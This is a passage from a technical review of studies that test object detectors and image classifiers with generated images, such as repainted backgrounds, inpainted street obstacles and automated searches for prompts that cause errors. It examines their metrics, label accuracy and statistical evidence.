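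The objects in Malik and colleagues' pictures may have grown less than the average Eshratifar and colleagues measured. Malik and colleagues chose photographs with clear objects and slightly enlarged the masks to protect the outlines. Eshratifar and colleagues' measure also counts any segmentation error outside the original outline as growth, and a few pictures in which the object merged with its surroundings could raise the average.

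Malik and colleagues report figures that help to estimate the effect, though for ImageNet photographs rather than COCO ones. After the backgrounds were repainted, they segmented the objects again and compared the new outlines with the old. The IoU was at least 0.8 in 70% of the pictures with caption backgrounds, 90% of those with colour backgrounds and 91% of those with texture backgrounds. They attribute the mismatches to failures of the segmentation model, but objects that grew during repainting would also lower the IoU.

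Three other comparisons suggest that the caption backgrounds have a labelling problem:

- **Classifiers hardly notice the caption backgrounds.** On the repainted COCO photographs, the average accuracy of classifiers falls from 87.2% to 85.7% with captions, but to 66.7% with colours. A classifier only has to name the largest object, so a second dog or a longer one does it little harm.
- **DETR still finds most of the objects.** With captions, its AP falls by 12 points but its average recall by only 5. Recall ignores false alarms, so this is what one would expect if the detector were reporting extra objects that have no label. Lower confidence in correct boxes could also explain it.
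- **The background gives the object away.** Malik and colleagues erased the object from ImageNet pictures and had CLIP models name it from the background alone. They succeeded for 20% of the original backgrounds, 25% of the caption ones and 6% of the colour ones. When the prompt was just the name of the object, they succeeded for 35%, perhaps because the generator had painted part of the object again.

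Malik and colleagues argue that unwanted objects do not cause the losses. On ImageNet pictures with colour backgrounds, a strong CLIP-type classifier scored 88.3%, down from 95.8% on the originals. When they added the colour background to the text descriptions that the classifier chose from, its accuracy rose to 93.0%. But this is weak evidence about detectors on caption backgrounds, because the test used a classifier and colour backgrounds are the least likely to contain extra objects.

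Captions and colours therefore probably lower AP by similar amounts for different reasons. With captions, much of the loss may come from labels that no longer match the picture. With colours, the outlines mostly stay intact and classifiers also become less accurate, so more of the loss probably comes from objects being harder to recognise. Malik and colleagues note that a textured background can camouflage an object, which would make it harder for people to see too. It would be wrong to subtract the 10.6 points lost with captions from the other losses, as if repainting always lowered AP by that amount.

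Newer generators can still have these faults. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) lists unwanted objects and mismatched colours as common problems and studies them in FLUX.1 Fill as well as in an older Stable Diffusion model.

### Pasting objects onto separate backgrounds

One way to prevent the generator from enlarging the object is to generate the background without it and then paste the object on top. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Beyond Contrast*, chose this method after trying two inpainting models, which produced blurry edges, extra objects and illogical scenes. They cut the objects out of 10,578 photographs and pasted each onto three generated backgrounds of seasons, skies or landscapes.

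AP fell from 19.1 to 16.8 for GLIP-T and from 22.7 to 20.1 for FIBER-B. Both are open-vocabulary detectors, which are told in words what to look for instead of having a fixed list of classes. The lower scores include the original photographs, which make up a quarter of the test set. If AP were a simple average over images, the detectors would score about 16.0 and 19.2 on the new pictures alone, a loss of roughly 15% each. Mask R-CNN lost 18% of its box AP with captions and 17% with colours.

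The similar percentages suggest that detectors have some trouble with new backgrounds even when objects keep their shape. But pasting introduces its own faults, such as hard edges, inconsistent lighting and misplaced objects, like a sofa floating in the sky. The detectors also had to find objects from descriptions, and a description that mentions the surroundings may be wrong once the background changes.

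Testers could check this more directly by having people redraw the boxes on a few hundred of the caption pictures, including boxes for any new objects, and calculating AP again. If AP returned to nearly 58, the drop would have come from labels that the repainting made inaccurate, not from worse detection. Testers could also pass the photographs through the generator without repainting anything, to see whether compression alone lowers AP.

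### LANCE and distorted objects

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues had already run a control of this kind on image classifiers in *LANCE* (2023). BLIP-2 captions the photograph, and a language model changes one part of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or another object in the scene. Stable Diffusion then regenerates the whole picture, without a mask. To keep the rest similar, the program first finds settings that reproduce the original photograph, then reuses the generator's internal links between words and regions.

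When Prabhu and colleagues regenerated the photographs with their original captions, the accuracy of four classifiers changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, but it fell by 4 to 8 points when they edited the captions. Passing a picture through the generator therefore has little effect on classifier accuracy by itself. However, this control does not cover objects that change shape during an edit, and detectors may be more sensitive than classifiers to small changes.

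Malik and colleagues object that LANCE distorts the object along with the background. They edited 1,000 ImageNet photographs with it and ran seven classifiers on the results, with and without the background:

| Average accuracy (%) | Original photographs | Edited with LANCE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background visible | 97.7 | 85.4 | 12.3 |
| Background masked | 84.4 | 71.6 | 12.8 |

The drop is about the same when the background is masked, so changes to the object could explain all of it. If LANCE had changed only the background, masking the background should have removed the drop. The two drops are not strictly comparable, because a classifier that sees only the object may be more sensitive to small changes in it. If the edit moved the object, a mask based on the old outline would also cut off part of it. Even so, the check is good evidence that LANCE alters objects. Malik and colleagues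 report no such check on their own repainted pictures, where it would have been just as useful.

People can usually still recognise the altered objects. Prabhu and colleagues showed 50 edited pictures to 15 people, who considered the original label plausible for 95% of the pictures. The participants gave background edits the lowest score for success, 3.3 out of 5, because these edits sometimes changed the wrong region. A distorted monkey may be harder for a model to classify even if people still recognise it.

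Distortion causes another problem for testing detectors, because a box drawn on the original photograph may no longer fit the object. Anyone testing detectors with LANCE would need to draw new boxes, and would lose much of the benefit of starting from a labelled photograph.

### Backgrounds optimised against a classifier

The optimised backgrounds caused the largest losses in the COCO test. Malik and colleagues started with the caption and, in the last few denoising steps, repeatedly adjusted both the compressed picture and the vector for the prompt. They did this to move the picture's features in a ResNet-50 classifier as far as possible from those of the original. The optimiser did not use either detector.

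The optimised backgrounds are most fairly compared with the caption backgrounds, because they start from the same prompt. Optimisation lowers Mask R-CNN's box AP further, from 47.40 to 37.10. On ImageNet, the object outlines are no worse with optimised backgrounds than with caption ones (77% have an IoU of at least 0.8, compared with 70% for captions), so the extra loss probably isn't due to objects growing more.

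A background optimised against the detector itself might reduce its performance more. On ImageNet, such optimisation cut the accuracy of the ResNet-50 it targeted from 98.5% to 2%, while the six other classifiers were still 14% to 32% accurate. However, Mask R-CNN and DETR often use a ResNet-50 as their backbone, which would help the effect carry over to them.

These pictures are doubtful examples of natural adversarial images. Changes late in the denoising mostly affect fine detail, so they may add patterns like those in perturbed photographs. Malik and colleagues also compared each set of ImageNet pictures with ordinary photographs using FID, a standard statistical distance on which lower scores mean closer. The optimised set scored 68 and the caption set 31.

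Malik and colleagues conclude that detectors withstand new backgrounds better than classifiers do, perhaps because they learn from objects in context, but their COCO results give this only mixed support. Relative to the original images, Mask R-CNN's AP falls less than the classifiers' accuracy with colours (17% against 24%) and textures (21% against 27%), but slightly more with optimised backgrounds (36% against 33%) and far more with captions (18% against 2%). AP and accuracy also measure such different things that it is hard to say what would count as equal robustness.

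### Backgrounds steered by a detector

*AUTHENTICATION* (Zarei, Jutras et al., 2025) used the detector's gradients to steer inpainting, with the aim of finding rare situations in which a driverless car's detector fails. The researchers kept a white car, a semi truck or a drone from a photograph and repainted the rest with Stable Diffusion 2.0 or the larger Stable Diffusion XL. They prompted the models for conditions such as fog, glare, snow, night and dust storms.

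During generation, the program adjusts the noise $\epsilon$ to make the detector's errors larger:

$$\epsilon_{\text{optimised}}=\epsilon+\alpha\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{od}}{\partial z_t}\cdot\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \epsilon}$$

The detection loss $\mathcal{L}_{od}$ measures the error in the detector's classes and boxes. The first derivative is the rate at which this loss changes with the compressed picture $z_t$ at step $t$, and the second is the rate at which that picture changes with the noise. By the chain rule, their product gives the direction in which changing the noise raises the loss fastest. The program moves the noise in that direction by an amount that depends on the step size $\alpha$. The formula adds a gradient to increase the loss, unlike detector training, which subtracts one to reduce it.

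How much computation the second derivative takes depends on which noise $\epsilon$ stands for. If it is the noise blended into the picture at step $t$, as in the standard training formula, the derivative is just $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. If it is the initial noise, the program has to trace its effect through every earlier step, which takes far more computation. Zarei and colleagues mention both refining the initial noise and adjusting the output at each step, so it isn't clear which they did.

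As with Lin and colleagues' patches, the generator pulls the picture back towards the prompt, but faint patterns that fool only this detector may remain. Zarei and colleagues describe the detector only as a model "such as Faster R-CNN" and report no test on a second detector.

### What the 6.58% failure rate counts

Zarei and colleagues report that 6.58% of the generated pictures caused a detection failure. This figure combines missed objects, false alarms and wrong classes, so it isn't a miss rate.

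The paper does not state the counts behind the 6.58% failure rate. It compares 76 generated car pictures with the original photograph, so the rate could be 5 of 76, with a 95% Wilson interval of 3% to 14%. But the paper also describes 81 failed car pictures and 11 failed truck pictures. If those 92 were all the failures, there would have been about 1,400 pictures in total, and the interval would be 5% to 8%.

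The larger total is more likely, although the numbers are hard to reconcile. Zarei and colleagues say they sampled at most 25 car pictures for each of the three types of failure, which would give at most 75 failed pictures, not 81. Both intervals are too narrow because the pictures are not independent. All of them were made from only six photographs of cars and five of trucks, so a detector that has trouble with one of those cars could fail on it against many backgrounds.

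Of the 81 failed car pictures, 46 had a missed object, 27 a false alarm and 24 a wrong class; some pictures had more than one of these errors. The missed cars are the most convincing failures, since the car came from a photograph. The false alarms are less certain because they often occurred on trees and signs in the new background, and Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that the generator sometimes added unnatural objects. Someone would have to check that the objects the detector reported were not in the pictures.

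The paper also reports no baseline without the gradients. Fog, glare and darkness can make a car hard to detect in any picture, so the same prompts might have produced just as many failures without steering. The 6.58% therefore doesn't show that the gradients helped. It is low for a method with full access to the detector, but there is no way to tell whether the steering was weak or the detector was good.

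Some of the failures persisted in examples where Zarei and colleagues changed the car's colour, turned the scene to winter or made the picture into a short video. Pictures that caused errors often had low contrast or autumn foliage, while those that caused none tended to have high contrast and bright green foliage. These observations come from selected pictures, without failure rates for each condition, so they are only hypotheses to test.

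The missing baseline would be simple to produce, because setting $\alpha$ to zero turns off steering. Testers could generate each picture twice from the same photograph, prompt and seed, once with steering and once without. If steering doubled the failure rate from 3.3% to 6.6%, they would need roughly 700 pictures of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if they compared each steered picture with its unsteered counterpart.

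## Unusual objects painted into street photographs

Inpainting can also replace an object on a photographed street while keeping the street itself. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, did this to test whether open-vocabulary detectors overlook unusual objects on a road. The main errors they count are missed objects.

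They report that these detectors miss generated objects nearly as often as real ones, and that the prompt and the object's position affect detection more than the type of object does. The first result holds for only about a third of the detector-prompt combinations. The effect of the prompt is well supported, but the evidence about position is weaker than it looks.

### How the detectors use a prompt

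The study covers four open-vocabulary detectors: Grounding DINO, YOLO-World, MDETR and OmDet-Turbo. All four use a language model to turn the prompt into vectors, but they combine those vectors with the image in different ways.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, start with more than 10,000 image features $X_I$ and up to 256 text features $X_T$, one for each piece of a word. The detector compares every image feature with every text feature and keeps the 900 image features with the strongest single match:

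$$I_{900}=\mathrm{Top}_{900}\Big(\max_{\text{text}}\big(X_I X_T^{\top}\big)\Big)$$

These 900 are starting points for boxes, much like DETR's object queries. Later layers refine them using both the image and the text, then score each box against each piece of the prompt. Rewording the prompt can therefore change which parts of the picture the detector checks, as well as the final scores.

YOLO-World extends YOLOv8 to accept text prompts. CLIP turns the nouns in the prompt into vectors. The detector mixes these with the image features at several levels and compares them with each candidate region. OmDet-Turbo selects promising image features as starting points and combines them with the prompt's vectors. MDETR joins the text and image features into one sequence and predicts which words in the prompt correspond to each box.

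Faster R-CNN, the classical detector in the comparison, takes no prompt and can label objects only as one of COCO's 80 classes. Many of the obstacles are not in any of these classes, so the comparison makes sense only if a box of any class counts as finding the obstacle.

### Making the obstacles

LostAndFound is a set of street photographs from five locations, with small objects such as toys placed on the road. Mütze and colleagues kept the 179 test photographs that had exactly one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels, about 55 by 55, so that people could also judge the object that replaced it.

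The painted-in objects are easier to detect than the rest of the dataset. Grounding DINO reached an AP of 54.9 on them with the prompt "object", whereas *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann, 2024) reports 25.4 for LostAndFound as a whole.

To get objects of every possible kind, Mütze and colleagues chose up to four random nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and joined them into a prompt ending in "hybrid". A version of Stable Diffusion then repainted an oval area where the real object had been. Masking an area is a sensible way to set the object's position, since *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023) notes that prompts alone give little control over where an object appears or how large it is.

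Ten rounds of two pictures per photograph gave 3,580 pictures. The researchers looked through them and removed those in which the generator had drawn no real object, leaving 3,539.

The second procedure mainly used NuImages, a set of photographs from car-mounted cameras. ChatGPT listed objects that are unusual in a street, mostly animals and household items, and each prompt described one of them "standing on the road". The generator painted the new object over an existing one on the road. After another manual check, 4,102 pictures remained.

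The manual checks deal with the worst problem of label validity, images with no object to find, but they don't guarantee that the prompted object is there. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze et al., 2026), a later study by much the same team, used Grounding DINO to check the inpaintings and found that 1,307 of 9,952 replaced cars had been replaced with another car. Such a car is still a fair target for a detector prompted with "object", but it isn't an unusual object.

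### Misses by detector and prompt

The researchers ran each open-vocabulary detector with five vague prompts. A box counted as a detection only if its confidence was at least 0.1 and its IoU with the labelled box was above 0.5. The table gives the percentage of objects missed in the LostAndFound pictures, first for the 179 real objects and then for the 3,539 generated ones.

| Detector prompt | Grounding DINO | YOLO-World | MDETR | OmDet-Turbo |
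|---|---|---|---|---|
| object | 14 / 16 | 88 / 89 | 21 / 38 | 15 / 25 |
| object . animal . person | 7 / 16 | 53 / 72 | 11 / 37 | 8 / 20 |
| object on the street | 9 / 26 | 26 / 49 | 10 / 31 | 30 / 26 |
| obstacle on the street | 34 / 38 | 95 / 99 | 42 / 40 | 14 / 36 |
| something on the street | 44 / 54 | 78 / 91 | 33 / 43 | 78 / 82 |

With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO misses 25 real objects and 582 generated ones. The 95% Wilson interval for the real objects runs from 10% to 20%, so the two miss rates are indistinguishable. In 7 of the 20 combinations of detector and prompt, including this one, the two rates are within five percentage points of each other. In the other 13, the miss rate is 9 to 26 points higher for generated objects.

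The prompt makes a much bigger difference. With "something on the street", Grounding DINO misses 79 of the same 179 real objects and 1,921 of the generated ones. No wording suits every detector. "Object" works well for Grounding DINO, but YOLO-World finds only 22 real objects with that prompt, compared with 133 with "object on the street".

On the 179 real photographs, YOLO-World reported nothing for "object" apart from those 22 correct boxes, so the prompt probably gave almost everything a score below 0.1. Its failures with this prompt therefore don't look like a failure to recognise particular things. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) shows how this can happen with another open-vocabulary detector, OWL-ViT, which drew the same box around a person for both "person" and "human" but scored it 0.199 for the first and 0.087 for the second. At a threshold of 0.1, the prompt "human" would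 miss the person.

Thakur and Singhal measured the effect of wording on ordinary COCO photographs, using only prompts that mean the same thing, such as "bicycle" and "bike". For Grounding DINO, AP at an IoU of 0.5 was on average 23 points higher with a class's best wording than with its worst. The gap was 7 points for YOLO-World and 5 for OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT. Sensitivity to wording is therefore not limited to generated objects, and some detectors are much less sensitive than others.

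The prompts that Mütze and colleagues used are not true synonyms. "Object" also covers parked cars and dustbins, while "obstacle on the street" should exclude most of them, so some of the differences may reflect meaning and not just wording.

A prompt that works on one set of pictures may also fail on another. When the researchers accepted looser boxes, Grounding DINO's score for generated objects on LostAndFound was 55 with "object on the street" and 20 with "something on the street". With the same prompts on NuImages, the scores were 24 and 73. (The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100.) The objects, inpainting procedure and streets all differed between the two sets, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal.

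Attempts to remedy this by combining several prompts have had mixed results. On RoadObstacle21, another set of real obstacles, Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann got an AP of 48.3 from Grounding DINO with "foreground objects" and 39.8 with "objects on road", but only 21.9 with both in one prompt. Running the prompts separately and merging the boxes gave 48.5, hardly better than the best single prompt. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) found no improvement from combining prompts in a different detection system.

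### Boxes that match nothing

The low threshold reduces misses but produces many extra boxes. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO produced 34,340 boxes on the generated set that matched no labelled object, almost ten per picture. At a threshold practical for a car, it would presumably produce fewer extra boxes and miss more obstacles.

Most of these boxes should not be counted as false alarms, because each picture has only one labelled object but the street around it is full of other things that "object" correctly describes. In their earlier tests on LostAndFound, Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann found that many of Grounding DINO's unmatched boxes were repeated detections of the same object. Other boxes were on gutters and drains, and these boxes are errors if the aim is to find obstacles.

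The extra boxes matter most for the comparison with Faster R-CNN. It misses 142 of the real objects (79%) but only 1,356 of the generated ones (38%), fewer than YOLO-World misses with any prompt. Its unmatched boxes also rise from 3.8 per picture on the real set to 11.4 on the generated set, so some of its matches may be due to the extra boxes. Such a low miss rate would otherwise be remarkable for a detector with 80 fixed classes. The open-vocabulary detectors produce about the same number of unmatched boxes per picture on both sets, as expected when the streets are the same.

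Perhaps Faster R-CNN drew several boxes with different classes around each strange object, or its two runs used different settings. Either way, the drop in misses is poor evidence that Faster R-CNN detects generated obstacles well. The precision-recall score, which penalises confident extra boxes, is 4 for Faster R-CNN on the generated set and 29 for YOLO-World with its best prompt.

### How well the boxes fit

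With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO's AP falls from 54.9 on the real objects to 19.8 on the generated ones, although its share of misses rises by only two points. Its precision-recall score rises slightly, from 65.2 to 65.9.

The scores differ mainly in how closely a box has to fit. The precision-recall score uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5, the loosest of the ten that AP averages over. If the precision-recall score is close to AP at 0.5, the average over the nine stricter thresholds must have dropped from about 54 to 15. Grounding DINO therefore puts a box near most of the generated objects, but the box rarely matches the label closely.

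Mütze and colleagues suggest that the generated objects lack realism. This may well contribute, since an object mixed from four random nouns often can't resemble anything real. It also makes many of the pictures doubtful as natural adversarial images. Nobody asked people how realistic the pictures look or whether the objects are easy to see.

But the labels are a more likely cause of the poor fit because, as with the repainted backgrounds, they may no longer match the pictures. The researchers made the oval mask from the box around the original object and kept that box as the label, but the generator doesn't have to fill the oval. If it paints an object 70% as wide and 70% as high as the box, a detector that draws a perfect box around this object gets an IoU of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the object counts as missed.

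The researchers noticed that the single objects from the ChatGPT list often came out smaller than the box, and lowered the IoU threshold to 0.1 for a second comparison. This raised Grounding DINO's precision-recall score from 66 to 81 for the WordNet objects, but only from 65 to 68 for the real objects, so by this measure the generated objects were easier than the real ones. A threshold of 0.1 is too loose to show that a detector has located an object properly. Still, the larger gain for the WordNet objects suggests that Grounding DINO had found some of the 582 objects counted as misses.

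The later study by Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues shows how badly such boxes can fit. They trained a detector on inpainted obstacles and tested it on RoadObstacle21. AP was 1.3 with the original boxes as labels and 46.9 with boxes redrawn by Grounding DINO.

That study also suggests that many misses are real detection failures. Grounding DINO often overlooked an inpainted object in the whole photograph, even though the prompt named the object. The researchers had to crop the photograph around the object to get reliable boxes. Cropping removes most of the street and makes the object fill more of the picture, so the object's small size or distracting surroundings could explain the failures.

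### The same scenes fail again

Mütze and colleagues made four versions of the WordNet set with slightly different inpainting settings. In each version, they counted how many of the 20 generated objects in each scene the detector missed. Most scenes had no misses, while some had misses almost every time. The counts for any two versions had a correlation of between 0.90 and 0.96, although the objects were different. The correlation with misses on the real objects was between 0.44 and 0.61. (The paper describes these figures as rank correlations in one place and Pearson correlations in another.)

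Correlations above 0.9 make the scene look almost decisive, but they compare totals over 20 pictures, in which differences between individual objects average out. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two single pictures of the same scene, the correlation between two totals of 20 is approximately

$$r_{20}=\frac{20\rho}{1+19\rho}$$

Values of $r_{20}$ between 0.90 and 0.96 correspond to a $\rho$ of roughly 0.30 to 0.55. The scene therefore has a strong effect, but a single result also depends heavily on other factors, possibly including the type of object. The paper does not report miss rates by object type, so it cannot rule out a large effect of type.

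The same calculation makes the link with real objects look stronger. Each scene has only one real picture, so it gives a single hit or miss. Even one more generated picture per scene would have a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the totals, and the 0.44 to 0.61 for real pictures is not much lower. The calculation also shows that the 3,539 pictures are far from independent. For estimating a miss rate, they are equivalent to about 300 to 500 pictures of unrelated scenes.

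All the generated objects in a scene share not only a position but also a mask, and therefore an approximate size and a labelled box. If the original box was an awkward shape that the generator rarely filled, the detector would appear to miss the object in every version. Distance, lighting and size could explain the correlation with the real objects, but a poorly fitting box can't, because the real objects' boxes were drawn for them.

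A control test by Mütze and colleagues gives the best evidence that position alone does not cause the misses. They replaced the object in each of the 179 photographs with a plain white oval and prompted Grounding DINO with "object on the street". It found 175 of the white ovals. When the ovals were grey, it found 162, the same number as with the real objects. With the same prompt, it missed 26% of the objects generated in the same places.

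Grounding DINO can therefore detect something in nearly all of these positions, provided that it stands out and fills the labelled box. The researchers ran the test to check whether the detector reacts only to the edges of a pasted area, but two smaller controls provide better evidence on that question. Grounding DINO detected only one of 16 pasted patches of road, and none of 21 areas where the generator had removed the object and painted plain background (the interval for the second rate is 0% to 15%). Traces of inpainting alone are apparently not enough to produce a detection.

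### Moving the object around

To separate the effect of an object's position from that of the scene, the researchers chose several LostAndFound photographs and made 2,000 copies of each. In every copy, they inpainted an object from a random prompt into a 100-by-130-pixel box at a random place on the road. They then mapped how often the detector found the object at each pixel, this time with a confidence threshold of 0.2.

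The missed objects were clustered in certain areas of the image. In scenes where Grounding DINO had detected nearly everything at the original position, it missed many objects elsewhere, such as in the lower right corner of one picture. In scenes where it had missed nearly everything, it did well at other positions. The clusters moved when the researchers changed the prompt or the detector. YOLO-World missed objects over most of the road, while Grounding DINO had a few distinct weak areas.

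The researchers repeated the test on NuImages with the prompt "robot" for every object, and the misses still formed clusters. Differences between classes of object therefore cannot explain these clusters, assuming that the generator drew a robot each time. Size in pixels cannot explain the clusters in the LostAndFound test, because every box there had the same size.

The position test does not rule out differences in appearance. The generator painted a new robot each time, and it adapts what it paints to the surroundings. A dark object on a shaded part of the road also has less contrast than the same object in sunlight. The generator may also fail more often in some places. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues report that inpainting on free road sometimes produces no object at all, and the description of the position test includes no manual check of its thousands of pictures. An area where the generator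 often painted nothing would appear on the map as a blind spot of the detector.

Research on other detectors gives no simple explanation based on position. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) found that padding, the extra values a network adds around the edge of an image, can cause blind spots in convolutional networks. But those should stay in about the same part of the image in every scene, and the blind spots here moved. *Zone Evaluation* (2023) reports that detectors do better near the centre of ordinary photographs, but that the pattern does not appear when the same objects are moved around a black background. An object's surroundings may matter more than its coordinates, as they did for false alarms on pasted stop signs.

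A cleaner test would paste the same 20 cut-outs of photographed objects at each of 100 positions in a scene, instead of generating a new object each time. It would still take 2,000 pictures. Testers would know each object's exact outline, so the labelled boxes would fit, and every picture would contain an object. If the detector tended to miss objects at certain positions whichever cut-out was there, it would have trouble with those parts of the scene, but if it tended to miss certain cut-outs wherever they were, an object's appearance would matter more than Mütze and colleagues conclude.

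## Automated search for prompts that cause errors

In most of the studies so far, people wrote the prompts in advance or a program combined words at random. An automated search instead uses the detector's results to choose the next prompt. The program proposes a prompt, generates images from it, scores how close the detector comes to an error, and checks that the images still show the right object. It then revises the prompt and repeats until the detector fails or the budget runs out.

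A search can find conditions that nobody thought to test, whereas fixed templates like those of Sato and colleagues cover only the changes listed in advance. But the three main studies of prompt search all test image classifiers, so their error rates don't apply to detectors. The same method should work on a detector if the search uses a different score.

### Captions of misclassified pictures

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, built an early version and tested it on a ResNet-50. The program starts with a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". Google's Imagen generates pictures until the classifier has made a chosen mistake 20 times, such as labelling the fly a bee. A captioning model describes these pictures, and the descriptions become new prompts. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's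 label for picture $x$ and $y$ is the right one, a description $z$ counts as a discovery when it raises the error rate:

$$P\big(f(x)\neq y\mid z,y\big)>P\big(f(x)\neq y\mid y\big)$$

The program then looks for a shorter description by testing each sentence separately and dropping adjectives. The table gives the results for three classes, in percent.

| Class | Words added | Any error: plain | Any error: with words | Chosen mistake | Plain | With words |
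|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | it is on a flower | 0.48 | 4.11 | Bee | 0.0014 | 0.72 |
| Crayfish | it is in a net | 0.93 | 6.31 | Chainlink fence | 0.00047 | 1.73 |
| Persian cat | the background is green | 0.11 | 0.64 | Snow leopard | 0.00022 | 0.0032 |

The comparison with a plain prompt is a strength of this study because it shows how much the added words matter, but it can require many images. Measuring how often the classifier mistook a plain Persian cat for a snow leopard took 9.1 million images.

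These error rates are low enough that Imagen's own mistakes matter. Wiles and colleagues report that Imagen draws the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, twice the rate at which the classifier mistook flies on flowers for bees. If Imagen sometimes drew a bee instead of a fly, the classifier labelled those images correctly. Photographs from Google avoid this problem, but the researchers checked only 30 per search phrase. Bee errors rose from zero to two when the fly was on a flower, and fence errors rose from zero to four when the crayfish was in a net, but differences this small could be due to chance.

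The search also missed a much worse prompt. When the researchers tried Persian cats walking in snow, the error rate was 8.15%, about 13 times the rate for the green background the program found. The program can caption only what the generator draws, and it presumably drew few cats in snow. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that their method can show that a failure exists but cannot rule out others.

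### A genetic algorithm over words

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, searched directly over the words of the prompt. Their prompt has an animal's name and slots for number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. Each slot has a short list of options, such as eight kinds of weather. They made the pictures with Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

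The search starts with 20 random prompts for each animal and gives each prompt $p$ a fitness score:

$$F(p)=\mathrm{ASR}(p)+0.1\cdot\mathrm{SEM}(p)$$

ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of the prompt's pictures that the classifier gets wrong. SEM measures how well the pictures match a text such as "a photo of a cat", using the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the pictures and the text. Prompts with higher fitness are more likely to become parents. A child prompt takes each word from one of its two parents, and each word has a 1% chance of changing to another option for the same slot. The program then picks survivors, again favouring high fitness, and repeats the process for eight generations.

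The program also saves queries by shrinking the vocabulary. In each generation, it takes the prompt with the lowest fitness and deletes two of its words, picked at random, from the vocabulary. This cut the number of queries needed to pass a 70% success rate from 201 to 127. However, the program may delete words that would have caused errors in another combination, because a prompt can score badly for reasons unrelated to those words.

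The next table shows the average error rate over ten animals, in percent. Combinatorial testing covers combinations of words systematically, without learning from errors.

| Source of the prompts | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | The same model fine-tuned on the ten animals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Random words | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6 | 31.5 |
| Genetic algorithm | 84.7 | 85.7 |

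Random words alone raise the error rate from 4.1% to 36.5%, so the template accounts for much of the effect without any search. The search raises the rate further, to 84.7%. This increase varies by animal and is largest for chickens, from 3% of pictures with random words to 77% with the search.

Some words recur in the prompts that cause errors. Among 198 misclassified pictures from the most successful prompts, 61% had "green" in the prompt, 53% had "stretching", 51% had "two" and 46% had "foggy". These figures may exaggerate the importance of individual words, because in a genetic algorithm a harmless word can spread if it was in an early prompt that succeeded for other reasons.

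Zhu and colleagues therefore put the common words into 12 new prompts, and the classifier got 35 of the 48 resulting pictures wrong (73%). The words matter as a group, but this test does not separate the effect of fog from that of, say, clothes on a dog. The researchers also used Google to find 50 photographs that matched some of the words and 50 that matched random words. The classifier got 42% of the first group wrong, compared with 14% of the second.

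### Transfer to other generators and classifiers

Prompts found with one generator often cause errors with others. Those found with Midjourney caused errors in 93% of new Midjourney pictures, 73% of Stable Diffusion pictures and 63% of DALL-E 3 pictures. Those found with Stable Diffusion caused errors in 73% of its own pictures and 53% of DALL-E 3's. Zhu and colleagues don't give the error rate for random words with each generator, so it is unclear how many of these errors are due to the search. One of the seven generators is called Real Cartoon XL, and a classifier trained on photographs may misclassify its pictures whatever the prompt.

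The pictures often fool classifiers that weren't used in the search. Those found by searching against a ResNet fooled 11 other classifiers between 86% and 92% of the time. Those found by searching against a ConvNeXt fooled it 77% of the time, and fooled nine of the 11 other classifiers even more often.

Zhu and colleagues take this near-universal transfer as evidence that the attack doesn't depend on a classifier's architecture. But it can also result from bad labels, because every classifier will appear to fail on a picture that doesn't clearly show the animal. Wiles and colleagues found much less transfer. They collected thousands of generated pictures that their ResNet-50 got wrong, and classifiers with more extensive training got only 39% to 53% of these wrong.

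### Edits proposed by a language model

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) presents Adversarial Scenario Attack, a method that starts from a photograph and searches for an edit that makes a classifier fail. Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model that also takes images as input, proposes three edits to the photograph: a new background, different weather, and a change of material or colour. The image editor FLUX.2 makes each edit separately.

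The classifier gives each class $c$ a confidence $F_c$. For an edit $p$ that produces the picture $x_p$, the score is the margin between the strongest wrong class and the right class $y$:

$$J(p)=\max_{c\neq y}F_c(x_p)-F_y(x_p)$$

A positive margin means the classifier is wrong. Suppose it gives a foggy fox 0.50 for "fox" and 0.30 for "wolf", and a fox at dusk 0.45 and 0.40. It labels both images correctly, but the margins are −0.20 and −0.05, so dusk is closer to causing an error. A score that only counted errors would be zero for both edits and would not show this difference.

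The program then combines edits greedily. It starts with the edit that has the highest margin, adds the next best with the word "and", and keeps the addition only if the margin rises. In the example, it would try "dusk and fog", then try adding the third edit to whichever version scored higher. This takes fewer queries than trying every combination, but it can miss a pair of edits that works only when the best single edit is left out.

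The best combination goes into the next round. The language model also receives feedback on which edits did well or badly before it proposes three more. When the classifier gets a picture wrong, the same language model compares that picture with the original. If the main object has changed or the picture looks implausible, the model rejects it and the search continues.

Song and colleagues allow 100 queries to the classifier per photograph. The first round takes up to five (three single edits and two combinations) and later ones up to eight, so the limit leaves room for at least 12 rounds. Most searches end much earlier:

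| Classifier | Success rate (%) | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 9.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2 | 13.8 |
| Swin | 89.3 | 12.8 |
| DeiT | 88.0 | 11.7 |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9 | 11.2 |
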